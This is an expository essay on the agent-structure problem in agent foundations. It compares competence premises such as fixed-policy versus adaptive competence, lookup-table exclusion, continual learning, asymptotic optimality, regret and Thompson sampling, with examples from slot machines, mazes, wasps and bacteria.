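# Learning or fixed-policy competence as the premise of agent-structure theorems

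## The conjecture about agent structure and its premise of competence

The agent structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical account of what an agent is. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a reference page on the forum that hosts much of the discussion, describes it as the question of whether systems that behave like agents necessarily have an internal structure that makes them agentic. Behaving like an agent roughly means pushing the world toward some outcomes and away from others across many different circumstances. People usually take the internal structure to include a model of the world and a procedure that searches for good plans.

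An agent-structure theorem would assume that a system performs to some standard in certain environments, and derive something about what the system contains. This assumption is the theorem's competence premise. It must be strong enough to exclude systems with no interesting structure, but if it is too strong, the theorem may not apply to any existing system.

*Behavior versus structure*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, argues that structure matters because a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas agent-like structure carries over. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture" and says either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, an observer can tell from performance alone that a system is at least somewhat agentic. If it is false, there can be systems that perform reliably across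 a wide range of environments without having agent-like structure, and anyone who thinks agents are the dangerous kind of AI should want to know how to build such systems.

### From Garrabrant's question to Wentworth's

According to Dovetail, the question of whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture entered agent foundations with a short post that Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2019. Garrabrant left both terms open and considered finding good definitions part of the work. A bad definition makes the question trivial. For example, if "agent-like behavior" means behavior that only an agent-like architecture can produce, the implication is true by definition.

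An obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that pairs every possible history of observations with an action. Such a table can imitate any agent but contains nothing resembling a plan. Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture allows for this case by holding that if a program behaves like an agent, then agent-like architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Filling in the table well may take planning, which would put the architecture in the table's causal history. The conjecture also covers a program that prints every possible table, because picking out the good one takes the same kind of work.

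Three years later, John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) restated the question in a form that someone might prove. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof, and Wentworth wanted to keep people from solving the wrong problem. The premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system's size or optimizing power grows. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that the premise was incomplete and suggested imagining a thermostat that could hold a room's temperature even against a hostile civilization trying to cool it. Wentworth agreed and added the word "robustly". The word is important because it is the only part of the premise that concerns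 how many different situations the system must cope with.

The conclusion is demanding because Wentworth requires the search process and the world model to be separable parts of the system. The search process takes in a goal or problem, from a fairly broad range of goals, and produces a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Showing that a system acts *as if* it had these parts is not enough. Wentworth gives no credit to the Good Regulator theorem, a 1970 result that any successful controller of a system is in some sense a model of that system, because it establishes only equivalence of behavior.

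Alex Flint, commenting under Wentworth's post, doubted that good performance could force such a clean separation between modeling and planning. One system might model the world first and plan afterwards, both by gradual improvement. Another could start with a rough plan and repeatedly sample a batch of candidate world models, adjusting the plan toward what would work in each and weighting each model by how well it fits the evidence. In the long run the second system should arrive at the same plan as the first, but its memory never holds a world model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint conceded that the second system would generally need more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modeling and planning apart. Performance alone may therefore be too little to establish Wentworth's conclusion, which may also require an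 assumption of limited resources.

### Histories, policies, value and regret

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) provides definitions for comparing competence premises that are general enough for nearly everything that follows. At each time step, the system takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history *h* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π maps each history to an action or to probabilities of actions. An environment μ maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. The system may not see the environment's whole state, and it may be unable to undo its mistakes.

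The value V(π, μ, *h*) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ from history *h* onward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V\*(μ, *h*) is the highest value that any policy could achieve in μ from *h* onward.

Regret keeps accounts from the first step instead. Over *T* steps it is

R(π, μ, *T*) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ).

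The policy in the first bracket may be tailored to μ, so it can act from the outset as though it knew the environment. Its performance is the informed optimum. Leike and colleagues describe regret as the expected reward that the agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy. Because performance depends so much on the environment, a competence premise usually requires low regret or high value across an environment class, the set of environments in which the system might find itself.

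Real systems seldom keep their whole history. A system's memory state is what it retains from that history and uses to choose its next action. Each observation updates the memory state, and the action depends on the updated state. The conjecture is about the internal mechanism that carries out the policy. The policy itself is only the outward rule, and many different mechanisms can carry out the same rule.

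### Altair's loose formalism

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Alex Altair, 2024) describes what an agent-structure theorem might look like. Altair had led a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, but the project was too short to find and prove a theorem. Altair acknowledges that the post does not even state a conjecture, since most of the objects in it have a type but no definition. It is still the clearest account of which pieces a theorem needs.

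The conjecture concerns a class of environments and a class of policies described in enough detail to specify their structure as well as their behavior. Each policy π runs in every environment for *t* steps and receives a single score, perf(π, *t*), for its overall performance. Policies that score below some threshold or have descriptions longer than *n* are excluded. The measure struct(π) then rates how agent-like each remaining policy is, from 0 for something like a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

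The theorem Altair would like is a guarantee of the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

for every policy that survives, where δ is the gap between the policy's performance and ideal performance. Someone who knew how large a machine-learning model was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then read off the least amount of agent structure it must have. A function ε that always equals 1 makes the guarantee true and worthless. The hope is that ε shrinks to zero as the runs get longer and the required performance approaches the ideal.

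Two conditions keep the filter from excluding every policy. The length limit *n* must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, because a very short program can do only so much. The performance requirement must also be relative to the ideal. With two possible actions, there are only 2^*t* action sequences in *t* steps, so only finitely many scores are achievable, and a threshold that rose forever would eventually exclude every policy. Altair also allows that the conjecture may be false, with some policies performing perfectly in the limit while having no agent structure.

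struct(π) is supposed to measure a structure with three parts. A world model predicts what will happen, a planning module generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values determines which outcome to aim for. Altair does not require any of these parts to be ideal, and expects there to be a large class of structures that resemble utility maximization and still perform robustly.

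Altair likens the world model in this list to Bayesian inference: it starts with no information about which world the system is in and updates as observations arrive. A delivery robot that leaves the factory with a correct street map of one city also has a world model in the ordinary sense, because the map lets it predict where each turn leads. But the robot does not need to find out which city it is in, and may have no means of doing so. Altair's hypothesis is about systems that could learn such a map from their observations.

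### Two ways to get rid of the table

For any policy that performs well, there could be a lookup table that performs equally well, so a theorem about structure has to exclude tables somehow. Garrabrant did this by allowing the structure to be in whatever produced the table. Altair prefers to filter the tables out and suggests two ways to do so.

The first is the length limit. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10^30 sequences of length 100. A program that computes the right action does not grow like this. A short program that matches a long table must exploit some regularity that allows the compression, and the hope is that agent structure comes from this regularity.

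Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, made the point quantitative. Harwood finds that even if a table uses the best possible code for its entries, so that common entries take few bits, its minimum size grows with the number of inputs tested. Suppose an observer tests a black box on 1,000 inputs, and all the inputs and outputs differ from one another. A lookup table would need 2,000 distinct entries of about 11 bits each, or roughly 22,000 bits in all. If the program in the box is shorter than that and answers every test correctly, it is not a table. The result doesn't establish what the program is instead, and it may even compute some other function that happens to agree on those 1,000 inputs. Harwood calls the result a very weak selection theorem, which seems right. Applying it also requires knowing the program's length, which an observer cannot learn from behavior alone.

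Altair's other suggestion is to widen the environment class. A finite table has finitely many rows, so a large enough class will contain situations it does not cover. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Winter Cross, 2026) proves a version of this. Cross takes a series of environments, each containing the last, and scores a policy by adding up its chances of success over every pair of starting state and goal. A table takes one default action in every situation it has no row for. As the environments grow, almost all the pairs lie outside the table, so its score eventually grows no faster than that of a policy that only repeats the default action. Any policy whose score outgrows the scores of all one-action policies therefore cannot be a table.

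Cross then assumes that policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. Cross shows that the automaton of such a policy must contain at least two distinct loops, tied to different actions. This structure follows from robust performance and the assumption about the kind of machine, but Cross admits that it falls far short of making the policy an agent.

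Lookup tables are still something of a concern. A March 2026 post, *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, proposes that large language models amount to enormous table-like collections of short circuits that feed into one another. This would explain how they could be capable while showing little sign of an internal optimizer. The post's author grants that long chains of written reasoning may let a model string together enough circuits to make the point moot.

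### The left wall, and what the premise should ask for

Excluding lookup tables may achieve little, as an example from Altair shows. The environment class consists of mazes without loops, and the performance measure is whether the policy ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, because all the walls in such a maze are connected and following them eventually leads past every corridor. A length limit doesn't rule it out, because it is only a few lines long. Adding bigger mazes doesn't help either, because the rule works in loop-free mazes of every size. It uses no map, no plan and hardly any memory. Altair wants the environment class to be diverse because even an infinite class can be too easy if one trick works everywhere in it.

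The measure of performance matters as much as the class. If the system is instead put in the same maze a hundred times and rewarded for getting out quickly, the wall-follower walks into the same dead ends on every run, and its regret grows by the same amount each time. A system that remembers the way out incurs regret only in the early runs, while it explores. A third system, with a map of this particular maze built in from the beginning, has no regret even though it never learned anything.

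Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume competence at many goals in one environment and prove that an outsider can extract a world model from the agent's behavior. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends their theorem to agents that choose at random and environments they cannot fully observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) starts from low average regret on families of prediction tasks and derives predictive internal memory. These premises all differ from the informal one that motivated the field. In an earlier post, *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair wrote that a process able to succeed in a wide range of worlds would seem to have to build a model of which world it is in and act accordingly, and asked how to prove it. But one of the possible theorems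 in the 2024 post is that well-performing policies end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in, and the system with the built-in plan would satisfy that theorem. This leaves open whether the competence premise of an agent-structure theorem must require the system to learn, or whether it is enough that some fixed policy does well.

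## What separates a learner from a fixed policy

Mathematically, a learning algorithm is a fixed policy. A policy chooses actions based on the whole history, and a learning algorithm is a rule for choosing the next action from past experience. That rule stays the same from the first step to the last. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that the policy in their definition of a successful learner is fixed, but its behavior can evolve. A single function can act one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, and it can adapt its actions to evidence in the history about the environment. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

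One of Cohen and colleagues' examples is a slot machine with two arms. The right arm pays out with probability 2/3 and the left arm with probability 1/3, so the best policy is to always pull the right arm. If there is a second machine with the odds swapped, and the player doesn't know which machine they have, always pulling right averages 2/3 of a payout per pull on one machine and only 1/3 on the other. A player can do better by keeping score. A payout on the right or a miss on the left adds a point for the right arm, a payout on the left or a miss on the right adds a point for the left arm, and the player always pulls the arm with more points. Both rules are fixed functions of the history, but only the scorekeeping rule uses it, and in the long run that rule averages 2/3 on either machine.

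*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes policy execution from policy generation by when the policy is created. In policy execution, a developer fixes the mapping from observations to actions before deployment. In policy generation, the system produces its policy while it runs, so nobody can inspect that policy in advance. But a policy generator, taken together with everything it might generate, is still one fixed function from histories to actions. The score-keeping player can be described as a single policy or as a generator that keeps choosing between "always left" and "always right". This report therefore needs a different way to distinguish a learner from a fixed policy.

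### What the system is told

It can come from what the system knows about its environment when it starts. There are three cases.

- **Case 1, known environment.** Whoever chooses the policy knows the environment. The delivery robot that leaves the factory with a correct map of its city is in this position.
- **Case 2, named environment.** The environment varies, but a domain index names it. The robot carries maps of fifty cities, and a technician sets a dial to the right one.
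- **Case 3, unidentified environment.** The environment varies and there is no dial. The robot has to work out where it is from the streets it drives down.

Fixed-policy competence is good performance in case 1 or case 2. Adaptive competence is good performance in case 3.

Case 2 is case 1 repeated for each environment, because a policy that receives a correct index amounts to a list of policies, one per environment, from which the index selects. Suppose the possible environments are μ₁, μ₂ and so on. With an index, each μᵢ can have its own policy πᵢ, whose value in μᵢ must be close to the best possible there. Without an index, a single policy π must come close to the best possible value in every μᵢ. "Close" must then allow for the reward lost while π finds out which environment it is in, since even the best slot-machine player starts with a guess.

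In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They observe that earlier theorems treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or domain index to a policy, so an outsider can extract a world model by querying the mapping with different inputs. In their own setting, the system starts in an undisclosed domain, and its action probabilities depend only on its memory state and the goal. Anything it has found out about its domain therefore has to be in its memory, whereas an index can supply that information directly.

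Uncertainty alone doesn't put a system in case 3. A robot with a correct map may still be unsure which street it is on, and may need to remember its last few turns. Case 3 can also be redescribed as a single known environment with a hidden fact. If a coin toss decides which slot machine the player gets, the player faces one environment, "coin toss, then machine", and may know everything about it except how the coin landed. Yamin and colleagues note that their setting can equivalently be described this way, with the domain as the only hidden variable.

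Whether a fixed policy can satisfy a premise therefore depends on how the premise combines performance across environments. Suppose the coin is heavily biased, so that the right-paying machine turns up 99% of the time. Always pulling right then averages about 0.663 per pull, against 0.667 for someone who always knows which machine they have. This non-learner would satisfy a premise that requires good performance on average over coin tosses, but not one that requires good performance on each machine.

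Removing the index doesn't always force the system to learn, either. The wall-follower from the previous section gets through every loop-free maze without identifying which one it is in. Yamin and colleagues call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and every state. Two domains that are not control-equivalent may still share an action that is good enough in each. The system has to identify its environment only when the class contains environments that look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there.

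### Feedback, outside training and changing weights

A policy can react to its surroundings without learning. A wall-follower, for example, turns the same way when it meets a wall, regardless of what happened earlier. To test whether a policy's response depends on its past, we can present the same observation after two different histories. A memoryless policy must respond identically (or with the same probabilities), while a learner may respond differently. Dependence on the past is necessary for adaptive competence but not sufficient. A robot that counts the parcels it has delivered also responds to its past, but the count may carry no information about which city it is in.

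An outside training process can also do the adapting. Suppose an engineer trains a controller for one chemical plant and installs it. For a different plant, the engineer would have trained a different controller. The engineer and the controller together adapt to the plant, even though the installed controller may not adapt at all.

A system can learn without changing its weights, the numerical parameters of a neural network, though people often treat such a change as the mark of learning. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a language model experiments on business software whose rules it doesn't know. The model edits a field in a record and looks for changes it didn't make itself. If editing the quantity on an order line also changes the total, a rule probably links the two. The system writes down each rule as a condition and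 the change that follows, and later refines or retires rules when the software behaves differently. The model's weights never change, and all the adaptation happens in the written list. A network that updates its weights during a run stores some of what it has learned in them. Both the list and the weights are part of the memory state.

### Adapting when actions have different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This is meant to exclude things that produce a good outcome by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

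Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, in which case its best way of reaching the right-hand square is to try to go left. In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

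Whether the mouse adapts to a change depends on how it finds out about it. Kenton and colleagues suggest placing the mouse in the same grid repeatedly and letting it adjust its decision rule between episodes. The experimenter keeps the change in place throughout and records the mouse's behavior after learning has settled, which strictly takes infinitely many episodes. If the experimenter instead makes a change in only one later episode, the mouse has no chance to adjust to it. Humans don't need the repeated episodes, because someone can tell them about the change. The formal results assume that the agent responds optimally to every lasting change, however it finds out.

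The definition is broader than adaptive competence because it compares the decision rules a system settles on in different worlds and leaves out how the system gets from one rule to another. A system that reads the cheese's location off a label can satisfy the definition as easily as a mouse that finds the cheese by trial and error.

The adaptation may also happen outside the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, will generally fail their test once training has ended, because the policy is frozen. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Garrabrant's conjecture similarly allowed agent-like architecture to be in a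 program's causal history. But a theorem about a system's internal structure can't rely on adaptation that happened elsewhere, so its premise has to specify where the system ends and how long it has to adapt. Adaptive competence requires adaptation during the run, inside the system, using only the system's own history.

### Learners that never settle

Abel and colleagues look for learning in the outward behavior of a single policy. They begin by choosing a set of base policies, which they call a basis. A learning rule then selects one base policy for each history. An agent λ counts as searching the basis if there is a learning rule σ such that

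λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

for every history *h* that can occur. In words, the agent always acts as the currently selected base policy would.

Searching in this sense doesn't separate learners from other agents. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent in any environment can be understood as searching infinitely many bases that don't contain it. They therefore ask whether the search ever ends. An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it acts exactly like one base policy forever, whatever happens next. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) paraphrases reaching the basis as having stopped learning. A continual learning agent is one that searches the basis and never reaches it.

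Abel and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten small grid worlds. At every step, the active world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another, and the agent's observations don't show which world is active. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. One version always gives new experience the same weight, while the other gradually reduces that weight to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that keeps adjusting earns more reward. They call the result unsurprising, but it shows a setting where adaptive competence requires learning that never stops.

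On the slot machines, a player can have excellent adaptive competence without being a continual learner. Let the basis consist of "always left" and "always right", and consider a player who keeps score for 101 pulls and then commits to the leading arm forever. This player ends up on the wrong arm less than once in a thousand games, but follows a base policy after pull 101 and so is not a continual learner. A player who keeps score forever is a continual learner, because a long enough run of bad luck could always reverse the lead. In practice the two players would nearly always pull the same arm. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions of their definition that require only approximate or highly probable agreement with a base policy, and these might treat the two players alike.

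The definition also includes systems that learn nothing. A player who alternates between the arms never settles on either base policy and is therefore a continual learning agent, despite ignoring every payout. If the machine's arms take turns paying out, alternating in step with them is the best policy, and a player who already knows the pattern can follow it without learning anything more.

Whether an agent counts as a learner also depends on the basis. An agent always reaches a basis that contains it, so the alternating player becomes a non-learner if "alternate" is added to the basis. Abel and colleagues respond that any definition of learning and convergence probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that practical limits usually suggest a sensible one. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be a base policy, with the training algorithm as the learning rule. This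 is a fair defense given the definition's purpose, which is to describe problems where the best agents never stop learning. But a competence premise about unknown environments should accept a system that identifies its environment and then stops learning, because settling on the right policy is a sign that learning has succeeded.

### Hard cases

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It works in rooms of many sizes without an index, but only because one rule suits them all. If someone has wired the switch to a cooler, the thermostat turns it on in a cold room and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It can't detect the fault, so it lacks adaptive competence over any class that includes such rooms. In a nearly identical example from Kenton and colleagues, an existing thermostat fails their test, but the thermostat together with its designers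 passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, a thermostat that keeps switching is a continual learner if the base policies are "always on" and "always off", but not if the basis contains all memoryless policies, because its own rule is one of them.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* follows chemical gradients by swimming in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that change its direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the cell compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if an attractant is increasing, it tumbles less and keeps going. Chemical tags on its receptors hold the memory for this comparison. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, call the mechanism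 a "derivative sensor" because it responds to changes and eventually stops responding to a steady background level that is not too high.

The cell therefore has some memory. If the environment class consists of dishes with food in different directions, the cell even has a modest adaptive competence, because a single reading of the concentration can't show which way the food lies and the cell finds out from its own recent history. *The cognitive cell* reports that this memory lasts from seconds to more than five minutes. According to *Bacterial memory in antibiotic resistance evolution and nanotechnology in evolutionary biology*, cells that have already swum through rugged gradients adapt faster and then make quicker progress, especially when their memory lasts about as long as the fluctuations they met before.

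The answer changes if the class is widened to include a dish where the attractant leads to poison. The cell would presumably keep climbing the gradient, and any correction would have to come from evolution. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent would then be the cell together with its evolutionary history. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the answer again depends on the basis. The cell searches forever if the base policies are only "keep swimming" and "tumble", but it has no search left to do if gradient-climbing is also a base policy.

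Philosophers and cognitive scientists often use the digger wasp as the standard example of a fixed routine. The wasp brings a paralyzed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the edge and inspects again, supposedly without end. In the usual telling, this happened forty times. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Henri Fabre and finds that the evidence was mixed from the start. At another colony Fabre visited, the wasps stopped inspecting after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in.

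Later studies found a similar mixture. One wasp tested by George and Elizabeth Peckham broke the loop after four displacements, after four again the next day, and after seven on the last day. Jane Brockmann's 1985 study tested 31 wasps with up to 15 displacements each. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Fifteen trials may not be enough to show that a wasp never adapts, because Gerard Baerends had seen wasps of another species break the loop after as many as twenty. Some repetition may also be useful. Walter Teschner noticed that certain wasps use the trip inside to turn around, so they can't skip it without learning a new movement.

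A wasp that skips the inspection after several failures is using its history to change what it does, which is adaptive competence on a small scale. It also passes Kenton and colleagues' test on a timescale of minutes, because its behavior changed when the consequences of going inside changed. The Peckhams' wasp doesn't seem to have carried the lesson over to the next day, although a single animal is weak evidence. Observations like these can't show whether a wasp meets Abel and colleagues' definition, because that definition concerns what the wasp would do forever.

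The cricket test also varies only one feature of a wasp's world. Baerends found that wasps with several nests adjust how many caterpillars they bring to each based on one earlier inspection, whose effect lasts into the next day. *An 'instinct for learning'* describes how a *Sphex* wasp leaving its nest first walked around the entrance and then circled above it in widening loops. Entomologists think wasps use such flights to learn the nest's surroundings. A wasp that can find its nest this way has adaptive competence across a class of landscapes, even if it fails the cricket test every time.

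A lookup table with a row for every possible full history can reproduce the score-keeping player exactly. Adaptive competence and Abel and colleagues' definition both depend only on the policy, so the table satisfies each of them if and only if the player does. The table also passes Kenton and colleagues' test if the experimenter gives it time to respond within a run and its rows cover the changed conditions. Requiring a system to learn therefore does not rule out lookup tables, and Altair's filters are still needed to do so.

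**A network with frozen weights and a long input.** *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* correctly describes a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, as a fixed parameterized function at the time of use. Such a model may still learn, depending on its input and memory. If the input includes the model's earlier actions and their results, the model can respond to what they show about the environment. Yamin and colleagues' case 3 doesn't mention weights, so such a network can have adaptive competence. A network can't have it if its only input is the latest observation and it has no other memory.

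Kenton and colleagues' remark about frozen policies needs the same qualification. An experimenter could secretly change what one of the network's tools does, let the network use it several times, and see whether its choices change. If they do, the system adapts within a single run, even though training has ended. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the network has stopped learning if the base policies are all possible settings of its weights, each treated as a policy over the full input, but it may still be learning if the base policies are memoryless. The result depends on whether the record of the run counts as part of what the system has learned or only as input.

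## Asymptotic optimality and lifetime regret as requirements to learn

A system that has to find out which environment it is in will lose some reward while learning, so a competence premise has to allow for that. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the system eventually does as well as it still can from wherever it has ended up, regardless of past losses. Sublinear regret counts every loss since the first step, but the total can keep growing as long as the average loss per step goes to zero. The difference matters most in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

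### The definitions

Suppose policy π runs in environment μ, and *h*ₜ is the history just before step *t*. The shortfall

Δₜ = V\*(μ, *h*ₜ) − V(π, μ, *h*ₜ)

is the gap between the best value still attainable and the value that π will actually get. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak requirement on this gap. Leike and colleagues work mainly with a third version, which averages over chance. Adding regret gives four conditions, each of which must hold for every environment in the class.

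- Strong asymptotic optimality: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1. Sooner or later the shortfall becomes negligible and stays that way.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/*t* → 0 with probability 1. Large shortfalls may keep coming back forever, but they take up a vanishing share of the time.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Δₜ] → 0. Large shortfalls may again keep coming back, but the chance of one at any particular step goes to zero.
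- Sublinear regret: R(π, μ, *T*)/*T* → 0. The average loss per step, measured against the informed optimum from the first step on, goes to zero.

Strong asymptotic optimality implies the weak version and the version in mean, but neither of those implies the other.

On the two slot machines from the previous section, all four conditions require learning. A memoryless player who pulls the right arm with probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)*T*/3 on the machine that favors the right arm and *pT*/3 on the other. These losses add up to *T*/3 whatever *p* is, so at least one grows in proportion to *T*, and only a player with memory can keep both sublinear.

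The player who keeps score forever meets all four conditions, while the player who keeps score for 101 pulls and then commits meets none. In the rare games where the second player commits to the wrong arm, it keeps losing 1/3 of a payout per pull forever, so its expected loss per pull settles at a tiny positive number when it should go to zero. A third player, who pulls arms at random for a billion steps before starting to keep score, also meets all four conditions. Leike (2016) acknowledges this weakness in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, noting that an agent can be as lazy as it likes because finitely many steps never matter to such criteria.

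An agent-structure theorem about real systems would need a convergence rate as well as a limit. Rates exist for narrow classes of environments. For example, no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(*KT*) over *T* pulls of a slot machine with *K* arms. For very broad classes, Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible.

### Exploring forever

How much a policy must explore depends on its effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the discount weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight.

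Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. Their proof starts with an environment that gives a reward of 1/2 for the action "up" and nothing for "down". A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since otherwise its shortfall from the optimal value would keep recurring. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, because it receives the same observations and rewards as in the first environment, so its shortfall never drops below 1/4.

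A randomized policy can avoid this problem because its probability of exploring can shrink toward zero while it still explores infinitely often. In 2016 it was still unknown whether this was enough for the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proved that it was, using an agent named Inq whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. The proof requires the agent's horizon to stay bounded.

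Inq is not computable, and neither is any other policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter argue this for deterministic policies by constructing an environment in which a computable policy fails. If a program computes the policy, another program can run it to compute its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy earns nothing forever in an environment where it could have earned the maximum. So no program can satisfy a premise that requires optimality in every computable environment, and a theorem meant for real systems has to use a smaller class of environments.

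### Thompson sampling step by step

Thompson sampling is the simplest policy known to be asymptotically optimal in mean over very broad classes. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between two treatments of unknown quality, and Leike and colleagues extended the guarantee to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent starts with a prior that gives every environment in the class some probability, and then repeats three steps:

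1. Update the prior on the history so far to get a posterior, the current probability of each environment.
2. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the posterior.
3. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then return to step 1.

On the slot machines, each point of lead doubles the odds that the leading machine is the better one, because a result that favors a machine is twice as likely if that machine is better. If the prior is even and the right-hand machine leads by *s* points, the odds that it is better are 2^*s* to 1. With a lead of 10, a Thompson sampler picks the trailing machine about once in 1,025 draws, while the scorekeeping player always picks the leader.

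We can see why this works by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups. Those in the first group have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does little harm. Those in the second predict higher rewards than the true environment offers, so following their policies brings lower rewards than predicted, which is evidence against them. Those in the third predict lower rewards than the true environment offers. Following their policies may bring exactly the rewards they predict, which gives the agent no reason to reject them. But the true environment never loses all its posterior probability, so the agent keeps drawing it or something equally good, and the rewards are then better than the third group predicted. Eventually only the first group has much probability left.

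This reasoning is enough for deterministic environments. Where chance plays a part, a disappointing reward may be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different proof. The agent's overall prediction, which averages over the posterior, converges to the truth along the path that the agent actually takes. An environment ρ that keeps some posterior probability also keeps being drawn, and so does the true environment μ. The optimal policies of both are therefore among those that the agent really follows, and ρ and μ must come to agree about what each of these policies would earn. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for the two optimal policies, at late times

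V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The chain shows that following π_ρ loses almost no value even though the real environment is μ.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a better reward may become available at any time, two steps off the agent's usual route. The agent has to keep checking for it, and once it has taken the first step, it must take the second even if the reward is not there. At that point its shortfall is at least (γ − γ²)/2, where γ is the discount factor (0.045 if γ is 0.9). This happens infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later list it as such.

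### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

Asymptotic optimality doesn't by itself imply low regret, because the shortfall measures only what is possible from the present history. The extra assumption that Leike and colleagues need is recoverability. An environment μ is recoverable if

sup over π of | E\*[V\*(μ, *h*ₜ)] − E^π[V\*(μ, *h*ₜ)] | → 0.

The first expectation is over histories that the optimal policy produces, and the second is over histories that π produces. In words, an agent that switches to the optimal policy at step *t* gets nearly as much reward from then on as if it had always behaved optimally, however badly it behaved before.

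Their theorem states that if μ is recoverable and π is asymptotically optimal in mean, then π has sublinear regret in μ, provided the discounting meets three conditions. Every step must have positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. Without the first condition, the agent could throw away reward at steps with zero weight. Without the third, it might keep exploring for a fixed fraction of its life.

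The proof splits the agent's loss into two parts. Asymptotic optimality makes the agent's value approach the best value still attainable, and recoverability makes that best value approach what would have been attainable if the agent had acted optimally from the start. The agent's value therefore approaches that of an optimal policy that knows the environment. The conditions on discounting then extend this result from discounted values to undiscounted total reward, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

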